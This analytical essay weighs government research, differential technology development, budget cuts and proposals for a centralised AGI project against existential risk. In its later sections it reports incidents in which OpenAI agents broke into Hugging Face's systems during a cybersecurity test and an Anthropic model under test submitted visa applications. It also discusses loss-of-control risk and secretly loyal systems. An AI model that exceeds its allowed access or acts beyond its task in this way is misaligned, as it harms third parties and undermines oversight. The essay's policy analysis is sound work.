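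Safety research can also make dangerous weapons easier to keep. In the early 1960s, members of Congress worried that allied soldiers, or anyone who overpowered the guards, could easily use American nuclear weapons in Europe. Coded locks eased that worry, and thousands of the weapons stayed there for decades. The risk from the deployments that the locks made acceptable should therefore count against their safety benefit.

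### Government testing of AI

AI is the largest risk on Ord's list, at 1 in 10, and governments have only recently begun spending money to reduce it. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute and £165 million for work on AI and biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

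The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets far less. For fiscal year 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but only "up to" $10 million to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NASA's asteroid program gets about four times as much as CAISI, even though Ord thinks AI is about 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI companies have their own reasons to test their models and no company has a similar reason to track asteroids.

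An AI company can keep an embarrassing test result to itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that governments build enough expertise to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances.

The clearest results so far are repairs to products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These cases show that outside testers find problems a company has missed. Finding such problems is still far from preventing an existential catastrophe, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic have since been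 involved in security incidents during testing.

An institute that removed one-thousandth of the AI risk Ord estimates would lower existential risk by 1 in 10,000, as much as the half-point reduction in the chance of nuclear war. A good institute could plausibly do this, but nobody could detect an effect that small.

A March 2026 NIST presentation lists CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The last two could well reduce catastrophic risk, but the first two could increase it if they help companies deploy powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them.

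American testing has also become harder for outsiders to judge. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary, classified system for assessing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes.

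The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. By November, officials had asked staff at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outsiders couldn't check the wartime ignition calculation either, but a testing program has to be right about every new model, not just once.

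A public record of government tests would be the best evidence of how large this protection is. For each model, it would need to state what the testers found, whether the developer already knew, and what the developer changed as a result. Governments could publish it after a delay and omit details that would help an attacker. If it showed that government testers had repeatedly found dangerous abilities that companies and private testers had missed, and that companies had held back or changed models as a result, governments would have a good claim to be reducing the largest risk on Ord's list. If companies had nearly always found the problems first, or had released the models anyway, the protection would look small, and the case for government research would rest mainly on vaccines and disease surveillance.

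## The case for slowing some research and speeding up other research

Critics of government research cite nuclear weapons, while supporters cite vaccines and well-guarded uranium. The same treasury pays for all of these, so both sides can be right about their own examples. Some people conclude that the risk depends on which projects get funded and which results arrive first, rather than on the total amount of research. They could support doubling a research budget if the extra money went to detecting new diseases, and still oppose a small grant for a new kind of weapon.

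### Changing the order of arrival

This view leads to a policy of differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002) because bans don't stop everyone. If a technology would make a lot of money and doesn't need rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably build it. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, since the ozone layer can survive a few factories still making the chemicals that damage it. But a nanobot that could copy itself in the wild might need to escape only once to cause a catastrophe. Governments that can't stop such a technology may still be able to influence when it arrives, and Bostrom wanted defences against nanobots in place before many countries could build nanobot weapons.

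In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. He considered research that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country did it and gained an advantage over its enemies. This exception is dangerously broad because almost any government would consider itself responsible.

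Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that governments use the idea when deciding which research to fund. They want funders to look for safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology itself less harmful; defensive technologies, which limit the harm from outside; and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels and the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a safety technology. But he notes that the military resented the locks, was slow to install them, and may have set the codes to strings of zeros.

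Sandberg's clearest example of protective research is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so governments and companies are trying to replace it before anyone has such a machine. They can't wait until then, because an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them years later. Cryptographers are still looking for weaknesses in the replacements. Broken encryption would be a long way from extinction, but the example shows why it matters to develop a defense before the threat arrives.

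A germ developed for war, like the smallpox the Soviet Union produced, is one of the clearest examples of a dangerous technology. It has no real peaceful use, and the world is safer each year it doesn't exist.

### Lions and lambs

Most technologies are harder to classify than these. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought it was hopeless to try. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that the danger comes from technological power as such, and that suppressing particular inventions is a false solution. Harmless techniques are such near neighbours of dangerous ones that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs", according to *Can We Survive Technology?*

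His evidence came from his own work, where officials had tried hard to keep secret military science apart from open science. Each time, the separation lasted perhaps five years. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within about ten years. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, because the forbidden work would have military uses. Only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban, and a world that had created such an authority would already have solved its international problems.

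Laser enrichment of uranium could make reactor fuel more cheaply than older methods, but the same technique could make material for bombs in a plant that is easier to hide. A ban would stop the fuel companies, which mostly obey the law, but it would do much less to stop a government that wants a bomb.

But von Neumann was arguing against a permanent separation. He granted in the same passage that a gain of even a few years can be important for military secrets, and differential technology development doesn't need more than that. The hypothetical weapon carries a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until a defence arrives in 2060. If secrecy delays the weapon from 2040 to 2045, the total risk falls from about 2% to about 1.5%.

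Now suppose the lions and lambs really are close together, and the same secrecy delays the defence by three years. The dangerous period runs from 2045 to 2063, and the total risk is about 1.8%. For small risks like these:

*Risk removed = yearly risk × (years the danger is delayed − years the defence is delayed)*

If slowing research delays both the weapon and the defence by five years, the dangerous period is as long as before. If it delays the defence more than the weapon, it makes things worse. Von Neumann's objection is strongest where the same research leads to both the weapon and the defence. It is weakest in cases like encryption, where people can build defences against quantum computers without building a quantum computer.

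### Speeding up is easier than slowing down

Bringing the defence forward from 2060 to 2055 would remove as much risk as delaying the weapon by five years, and nobody would have to enforce a ban. Sandberg prefers speeding up protective research to slowing dangerous research. Researchers fight cuts to their field and welcome new grants. A protective technology also needs only one willing funder, while preventing a dangerous one requires everybody to refuse to build it.

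Suppose ten funders judge a project independently, and each has a 10% chance of funding it. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Having many funders is therefore harmful when the project is a new weapon, but helpful when it is a new vaccine that most of them have wrongly dismissed.

Money can also speed up the development of a technology. Sandberg thinks the atomic bomb and the Moon landing each came at least a decade sooner because a superpower spent so much on them, though few protective projects will get that much money. Solar power is a more realistic model. Governments and companies kept paying for it while it was uncompetitive, and the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped.

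Attempts to slow technologies have had mixed results. A treaty banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and the ban has mostly held. American controls on exporting strong encryption failed in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large and visible, few people want the technology, and one body can decide. The equipment needed to make hydrogen bombs is far larger and easier to see than the equipment needed to write software.

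Withholding money is weaker than a ban. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders carried on and some states put in their own money.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a version of the idea that puts more weight on speeding up defence than on slowing offence, according to *Beyond Defensive Technology*. But defences can also have drawbacks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that a country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war, and its enemies may attack before the bunkers are finished.

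### Telling which is which

A funder can also pick the wrong projects. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. He was told the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. Sandberg recounts that American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. If military censors could miss that use, a civilian grant committee will also fail to foresee some uses of the research it funds.

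Slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research quickly becomes less effective as funders misjudge which is which. Suppose dangerous and protective projects are equally common and equally powerful, and a funder shifts money towards whatever looks protective. Because each mistake cancels a success, a funder who is right three-quarters of the time gets half the benefit of a perfect one, and a funder who is right half the time gets none.

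Sandberg thinks a technology's danger is easier to predict when the danger is part of what defines the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one long before anyone built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. This suggests slowing or speeding up only research that is clearly dangerous or clearly protective. A government could refuse to fund new biological weapons, pay generously for better masks and disease sensors, and leave most physics, chemistry and medicine alone.

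It is harder to decide whether to slow AI research or speed it up. In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help build defences against nanotechnology and because humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. Sandberg reports that people in AI safety still dispute this argument, though they broadly agree that methods for controlling powerful AI should come before the powerful AI. People who accept differential technology development can therefore still disagree about whether to speed up AI.

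### What the 2013 cuts stopped

Differential technology development needs somebody to choose. The 2013 commenter was defending a government shutdown, which nobody had designed to reduce existential risk.

That shutdown lasted 16 days. The CDC sent home about two-thirds of its staff and stopped its routine flu tracking. The NIH and the NSF stopped processing new grants, and the NIH's research hospital turned away most new patients. NASA sent home nearly everyone. It stopped preparing a Mars orbiter whose launch window was weeks away, then won an exemption and launched it on time.

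Military work got much better treatment. Just before the shutdown began, Congress passed a law to keep paying the troops and the civilians who supported them. Within a week the defence secretary used it to recall most of the roughly 350,000 Defense Department civilians who had been sent home. Contractors could continue on money from earlier budgets, which also kept the nuclear weapons laboratories open. The commenter had hoped the shutdown would slow military AI researchers, but it probably slowed the people tracking flu more.

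Federal research spending in 2013 was about $124 billion, 52% of it for defence, according to the Center for American Progress's *Sequestering American Innovation* (2013). The sequester, a set of across-the-board cuts that began that March, took about 5% from most civilian programs that depend on yearly budgets and nearly 8% from the defence programs it covered. President Obama exempted military pay, so weapons research and other defence spending absorbed more of the cut.

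Marion (2013) reports in *US sequestration, shutdown cuts target scientific research* that the NIH lost $1.55 billion and had to "apply the cut evenly across all programs, projects, and activities". Marion was writing for a socialist site that blamed capitalism for the cuts, but the figure is consistent with a 5% reduction. The NIH listed a universal flu vaccine among the projects that budget troubles would delay. In a survey Marion describes, only 2% of 3,700 researchers said their institutions had given them money to make up for federal cuts.

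An across-the-board cut like this doesn't distinguish dangerous research from protective research, so its effect on risk depends on what the government was already funding. In the hypothetical program, a weapon adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and protective work removes 0.3. If both effects shrink in proportion to their budgets, cutting the weapon's budget by 7.8% removes 0.0156 points of risk, and cutting the protective budget by 5% adds 0.0150 points. Together, the cuts lower existential risk by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, while also reducing a good deal of ordinary science.

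### Who bore the earlier cuts

Over a longer period, American budget cuts look more favourable to the commenter. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) examines the years in which the US government cut spending to reduce its deficit: 1988, 1990 to 1998, and 2011 to 2013. Federal research shrank as a share of the economy in all of them. Defence research accounted for most of the decline, while civilian research held roughly steady or grew.

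If defence research is the dangerous part, these cuts fell on the right research by accident. But the largest cuts came after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had less reason to develop new weapons. A general cut made during a rivalry with China might not fall on the same kind of research. Some defence research is also protective, so even the 1990s cuts may have ended some work that reduced risk.

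Fieldhouse and Mertens also calculate that research accounted for an average of 26% of the spending cuts in those years, which would be a large share for such a small part of the budget. This probably overstates deliberate cuts to research, because they compare the spending cuts with the fall in research spending as a share of GDP, and that share falls whenever the economy outgrows a flat budget. If research is 1% of GDP and its budget stays flat while the economy grows by 5%, the share drops by about 0.05 percentage points, which equals the average yearly fall they report.

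Federal research spending fell 12% after inflation from 2011 to 2013 and had recovered less than half of that loss four years after the cuts ended. A laboratory that has dismissed its staff can't resume its work right away, so a brief slowdown in spending may delay results for much longer, in vaccine research as well as weapons design.

### The 2025 and 2026 budgets

Congress rejected the deep cuts to civilian research that the White House proposed for 2026. It gave the NIH about $48.7 billion, roughly $400 million more than in 2025. The NSF received $8.75 billion, down from $9.06 billion, and the CDC stayed at about $9.2 billion. These are total figures, and much of the CDC's budget goes to public health work other than research.

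The regular 2025 budget gave the Defense Department about $141 billion for research, development and testing, about $7 billion less than in 2024. But in July 2025 a separate law added about $150 billion for the military, to be spent over several years, including around $25 billion for missile defence and money for drones and military AI.

Judging by these totals, civilian science came through with little damage, but the totals hide what happened to particular programs. During 2025 the administration cancelled thousands of NIH and NSF grants, although courts restored some of them. Several of the largest cancellations hit preparations for a pandemic:

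- In March the NIH ended a $577 million program to find antiviral drugs against several families of viruses that could cause pandemics.
- In May the health department cancelled awards worth more than $700 million for Moderna to develop vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic flu strains.
- In August it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

Makers can design an mRNA vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, which is how Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine so quickly. That speed could be a vaccine's most important feature against an engineered virus.

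The administration justified these choices by saying that the antiviral program had lost its purpose when the COVID-19 pandemic ended, and that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against infections like flu. It also put $500 million into universal vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses, and halted funding for some dangerous pathogen experiments. Officials could describe these changes as moving money from worse research to better research, which is what differential technology development recommends. But manufacturers have to grow a virus before they can inactivate it, which usually takes longer than making an mRNA vaccine from its genetic sequence. If the main fear is a fast-moving engineered pandemic, giving up mRNA projects to pay for whole-virus vaccines is probably a change for the worse.

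The government did not cancel AI testing outright, but CAISI's maximum funding for 2026 was about 2% of the value of the mRNA projects. The 2027 budgets are still unsettled, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### Sorting the budget line by line

Past slowdowns in government research have affected different programs. The 2013 shutdown spared much of the military but stopped disease tracking. The sequester cut almost everything, and defence somewhat more. The end of the Cold War shrank weapons research, while the cancellations of 2025 fell heavily on pandemic vaccines and drugs. Someone who wants to reduce dangerous research therefore has little reason to welcome a general slowdown before seeing which programs it would stop. Asking Congress to cancel a particular weapon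 is much more likely to achieve that goal.

A better test would need the budget of each program and a judgment of whether its content is protective, dangerous or neither. Some of the budget data exists, since US budget law divides spending into "programs, projects, and activities", the same units the NIH had to cut evenly in 2013. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* defines these as any item with its own dollar amount in the spending laws or the reports that accompany them. It also repeats a long-standing rule that agencies must send Congress a plan showing the money for each item within 45 days of a budget becoming law.

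Budget lines are often too broad. One line can fund an entire NIH institute, including both vaccine development and risky work on pathogens, so analysts would have to examine individual grants. They would also need access to secret military programs, or at least an honest summary from someone with access. People with different views on existential risk could then rate each project without knowing whether it had lost funding, and compare their ratings with what the cuts of 1990 to 1998, 2013 and 2025 stopped.

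A general slowdown would look much better than it does now if dangerous projects had consistently lost a larger share of their funding than protective ones, and the protective losses were small or easy to replace. If protective projects had lost more, even someone who agrees with the commenter about the average research result should oppose such cuts.

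## The case for putting the most dangerous research under government control

Congress can't stop the most advanced AI research by refusing to fund it, as it can with a weapons program, because companies pay for most of the research themselves. Some people who worry about existential risk therefore want the government to take charge of AI. They argue that if governments stay out, a handful of companies will race to build AGI, and each will have a reason to skimp on safety to avoid falling behind.

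The most ambitious proposal is a centralised AGI project, a single effort under government direction that replaces the competing companies. If companies would otherwise build AGI at about the same time, the project isn't responsible for the whole danger of AGI, only for a difference:

*Effect of centralising = risk from AGI built by the government − risk from AGI built by companies*

A negative result means centralising makes existential catastrophe less likely. Centralising could reduce the risk even under a careless government, if the companies would have been more careless.

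### Proposals for a national project

The best-known argument for a state-led project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he predicts that within a few years it will be obvious that AGI is close. He expects the leading companies to then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) under the US government, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

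One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for favouring government control is espionage. He argues that a start-up isn't equipped to run the country's most important defence project and has little hope of keeping out a determined state's spies. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says he wants the labs to be as secure as a stealth bomber program and expects the state to absorb them by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner also calls himself a believer in the private sector, and he takes comfort that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years".

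That record is less reassuring than it seems. Throughout those 200 years, a president who wanted to defy Congress and the courts would have needed thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check.

Aschenbrenner's argument is also partly a forecast, and a government takeover could be likely without being a good idea. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that a takeover is inevitable, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without taking over.

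In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and the commission wanted the Pentagon to give the work its highest priority rating (MeriTalk). But the money would go to leading AI, cloud computing and data centre companies under multiyear contracts (*U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, 2024).

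The commission borrowed the name of the Manhattan Project but proposed something closer to the wartime research office that came before it, which funded research that others ran. Contracts like these could speed up the race between companies without giving the government much more control over safety. By the formula above, this might be worse than either a real national project or leaving the companies alone.

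*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) puts the security problem more strongly than Aschenbrenner does. It reports that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, but warns that a national project wouldn't be easy to set up or secure.

Some people on the left also want a takeover, but to keep AI away from oligarchs. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. The two camps would probably build very different institutions, because a project to beat China needs to be fast and secret, while one meant to keep power from oligarchs needs to be open to public view.

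### An allied project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to train the largest models at a few heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening to other countries than a project led by one state or by big technology companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

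Countries and companies would join because they need advanced chips, which the partners could withhold from anyone who stayed out. Chips give the partners leverage because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if people learned to train powerful models with less computing power, or on computers spread over many sites.

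If several governments were involved, more people could object to a reckless decision, but each new member would also give spies another way in. Timing is a bigger problem. Belfield expects that such institutions may take years or decades to build, and many forecasters expect AGI sooner than that.

### Designing a project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but asks how it could do so with less risk. A careless project, Hastings-Woodhouse warns, might do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. Interviews with experts led to seven recommendations:

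- ways for staff to report dangers quickly and to dissent
- rules for when work must pause
- a board with legal power to block decisions
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that tracks rival countries and prepares for crises
- research on how to verify international agreements
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

If a model shows a dangerous new ability, the technical team immediately reports it to the board, the auditors and the risk team. The threshold for reporting is well below the threshold for pausing, so the board has time to think before the danger becomes intolerable. Either staff or leaders can call an emergency pause. At each formal checkpoint, the developers have to make a positive case that continuing is safe, so a lack of evidence of danger isn't enough.

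The reports also have to come often. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective computing power (which also counts improvements in software) doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would therefore test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US alert system that began in 1959. In its first year it cut the time that urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

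Most of these features would improve a private company too. The veto is the exception, because Congress would have to give the board its legal power. It is also the feature most likely to fail under pressure, since the officials running the project would have promised to beat China and the board would be asking them to stop.

### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones. They argue that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps by less than it seems, because teams inside a project can race each other and, without a single project, governments can still slow companies down through regulation. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies look for faults in rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and have a reason to build safer products if customers can recognise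 them.

Centralising AI development could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling all Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before building superintelligence. But China might speed up in response, and a large bureaucracy might be slower and less inventive than several companies. A pause could also be politically harder, because a government that had centralised AI to beat China would struggle to explain why it was stopping.

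A single project would have fewer systems to protect against theft, and it could use the government's best security. But it would attract heavier attacks, perhaps sooner. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure several companies instead, by helping them or by imposing strict standards.

Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project could then be more than twice as likely as any one company to lose its model and still reduce the overall risk of theft. But if only the leading company has a dangerous model, the chance is 10%, and centralising helps only if the single project is more secure than that company. The argument is therefore strongest when the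 companies' models are about equally dangerous.

The companies seem to need help with security. According to Belfield, none of them reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND in 2024, so a criminal gang or a disloyal employee might have breached their security. But government security can fail too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one.

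Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. With no rival companies, fewer outsiders would have the skill or the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would be close to the president, and everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. Someone inside could more easily make the systems secretly loyal to one person or group. At worst, a small group could take permanent control of the country. A permanent dictatorship that ruined humanity's prospects would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

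A well-designed project could limit this danger, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But that arrangement would last only as long as the government's policy did, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its models to survive. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became so powerful.

They conclude that the overall effect of centralising is "very unclear". Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they list several ways they could be wrong. For example, the danger from uncontrolled AI might outweigh the danger of dictatorship. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many others do, and they haven't calculated the trade-off.

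Whether centralising research makes the world safer can depend on how large the risk from uncontrolled AI is to begin with. Suppose, using invented figures, that centralising removes one-eighth of that risk but adds 2 percentage points of risk from permanent dictatorship. If the AI risk starts at 8%, centralising removes 1 point and adds 2, which raises the overall risk. If it starts at 40%, centralising removes 5 points and adds the same 2, which lowers the overall risk. People who agree about how governments behave could therefore still disagree about centralising because they disagree about how dangerous uncontrolled AI is.

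### Whether one project is easier to halt

Two researchers at MIRI, the AI safety organisation that the 2013 commenter had in mind, oppose a national project even though they are very pessimistic about AI. But in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see an advantage in centralising, because one authority could impose safeguards on all the leading work at once. They consider a halt the most important safeguard. A government that ran the only project could order it to stop, while stopping several companies would take new laws or an agreement between rivals.

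But they rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

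Barnett and Scher based these ratings on judgement, not calculation. They think a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but would make war and tyranny more likely. The project's leaders would have the power to halt development, but they would also have strong reasons not to, because Barnett and Scher expect the project to be part of an arms race. They would rather build the means for an international halt directly, and they suggest research on how a national project could change course if a government started one anyway.

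### The case against government ownership

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer rejects every version of the idea. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company, and to reports that senior Trump administration officials had discussed shares or profit-sharing with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and shares and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both would let officials choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, and would harm competition, innovation and free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

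The objection that government control would slow innovation is weak for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Thierer's view that markets discover what works is more relevant, because nobody yet knows how to control very powerful AI, and a single project might put all its resources into the wrong method. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to safety its own team, which helps as long as the same leaders don't control every team's budget.

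Soft nationalisation has another drawback. A government that owned half of every AI company would make money from the products it was supposed to restrict. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. Critics accused it of being too soft on the industry, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to split it up.

### How well companies and governments have done

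The companies' recent record is poor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing months before the break-in and that staff concerns about security had gone unheeded. Supporters of a national project expect this behaviour from companies in a race.

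According to Duball, nobody in the industry has called more loudly for slower development than Anthropic's chief executive. But his company has had an incident too. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Neither incident led to a catastrophe, but that may be only because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. The absence of a catastrophe therefore becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

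Still, both incidents became public, and so did the concerns of OpenAI's staff. In a secret national project, staff might see the same failures and have no way to tell anyone outside. The US government did not let outsiders check the wartime ignition calculation, and it has declined to release key documents about its current framework for testing AI. Other governments have done worse. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and for over a decade the authorities blamed contaminated meat.

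Governments' outside advisers haven't always been independent either. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a new book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that some American experts during the Cold War advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. An AGI project would have trouble finding independent advisers, because most people who understand the technology well enough to review it have worked for the companies that build it.

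The best evidence for government control is governments' record with nuclear weapons. In more than eighty years, there has been no accidental nuclear explosion. Luck played a part, as when a US bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, but no AI company has managed anything as dangerous for as long.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) explains why this record may be a poor guide to AI. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a government launches it, while an AI model could do most of its damage after a company has released it and people with bad intentions have started to use it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Governments have kept them fairly safe by locking them up, but a locked-up AI model would lose most of its economic value. Whoever controls AI has to keep deciding who may use it and for what, and experience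 guarding warheads does little to prepare a government for those decisions.

Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect. The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the heads of AI companies can decide to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Moving control of AGI from a chief executive to a president would still leave one person in charge. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and a public or private AI project could adopt the same rule.

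Courts also have more power over companies than over governments. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion and that Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. Suing a government is usually harder, especially when the evidence is secret. This favours letting companies develop AI while giving the government real power to stop them.

### The White House accord

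The United States has no such arrangement. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that formalises self-regulation, on September 29, 2026. (The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence".) The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

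President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump also said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. That is a reason to doubt that a government could run an AGI project well, but also to doubt the outside auditors the accord relies on.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December on a schedule. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees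 a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells such assessments.

The government has become more involved without taking control. The director of national intelligence chairs a new AI task force, which has told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its first action was a response to the visa applications from Anthropic's model (Gold). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But the June executive order on early access to new models gave officials no authority to block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).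 The voluntary safety pact mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

### Testing who is safer

The disagreement over theft would be fairly easy to test. The government could hire a team of skilled attackers to try to steal a dummy model from each leading company and from a government laboratory, with the same time and money for each target. If the team succeeded at most of the companies but failed at the laboratory, the weakest-link argument would look much stronger. If it also succeeded at the laboratory, centralising would put everything in one insecure place.

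Judgement under pressure is harder to test, because no government has yet run an AGI project. The closest comparison would be the advanced AI systems that military and intelligence agencies run themselves. An inspector with access to both kinds of agency could record, for each serious warning, how long the work continued before someone stopped it and whether the person who gave the warning kept their job. The inspector could publish the totals without revealing secrets.

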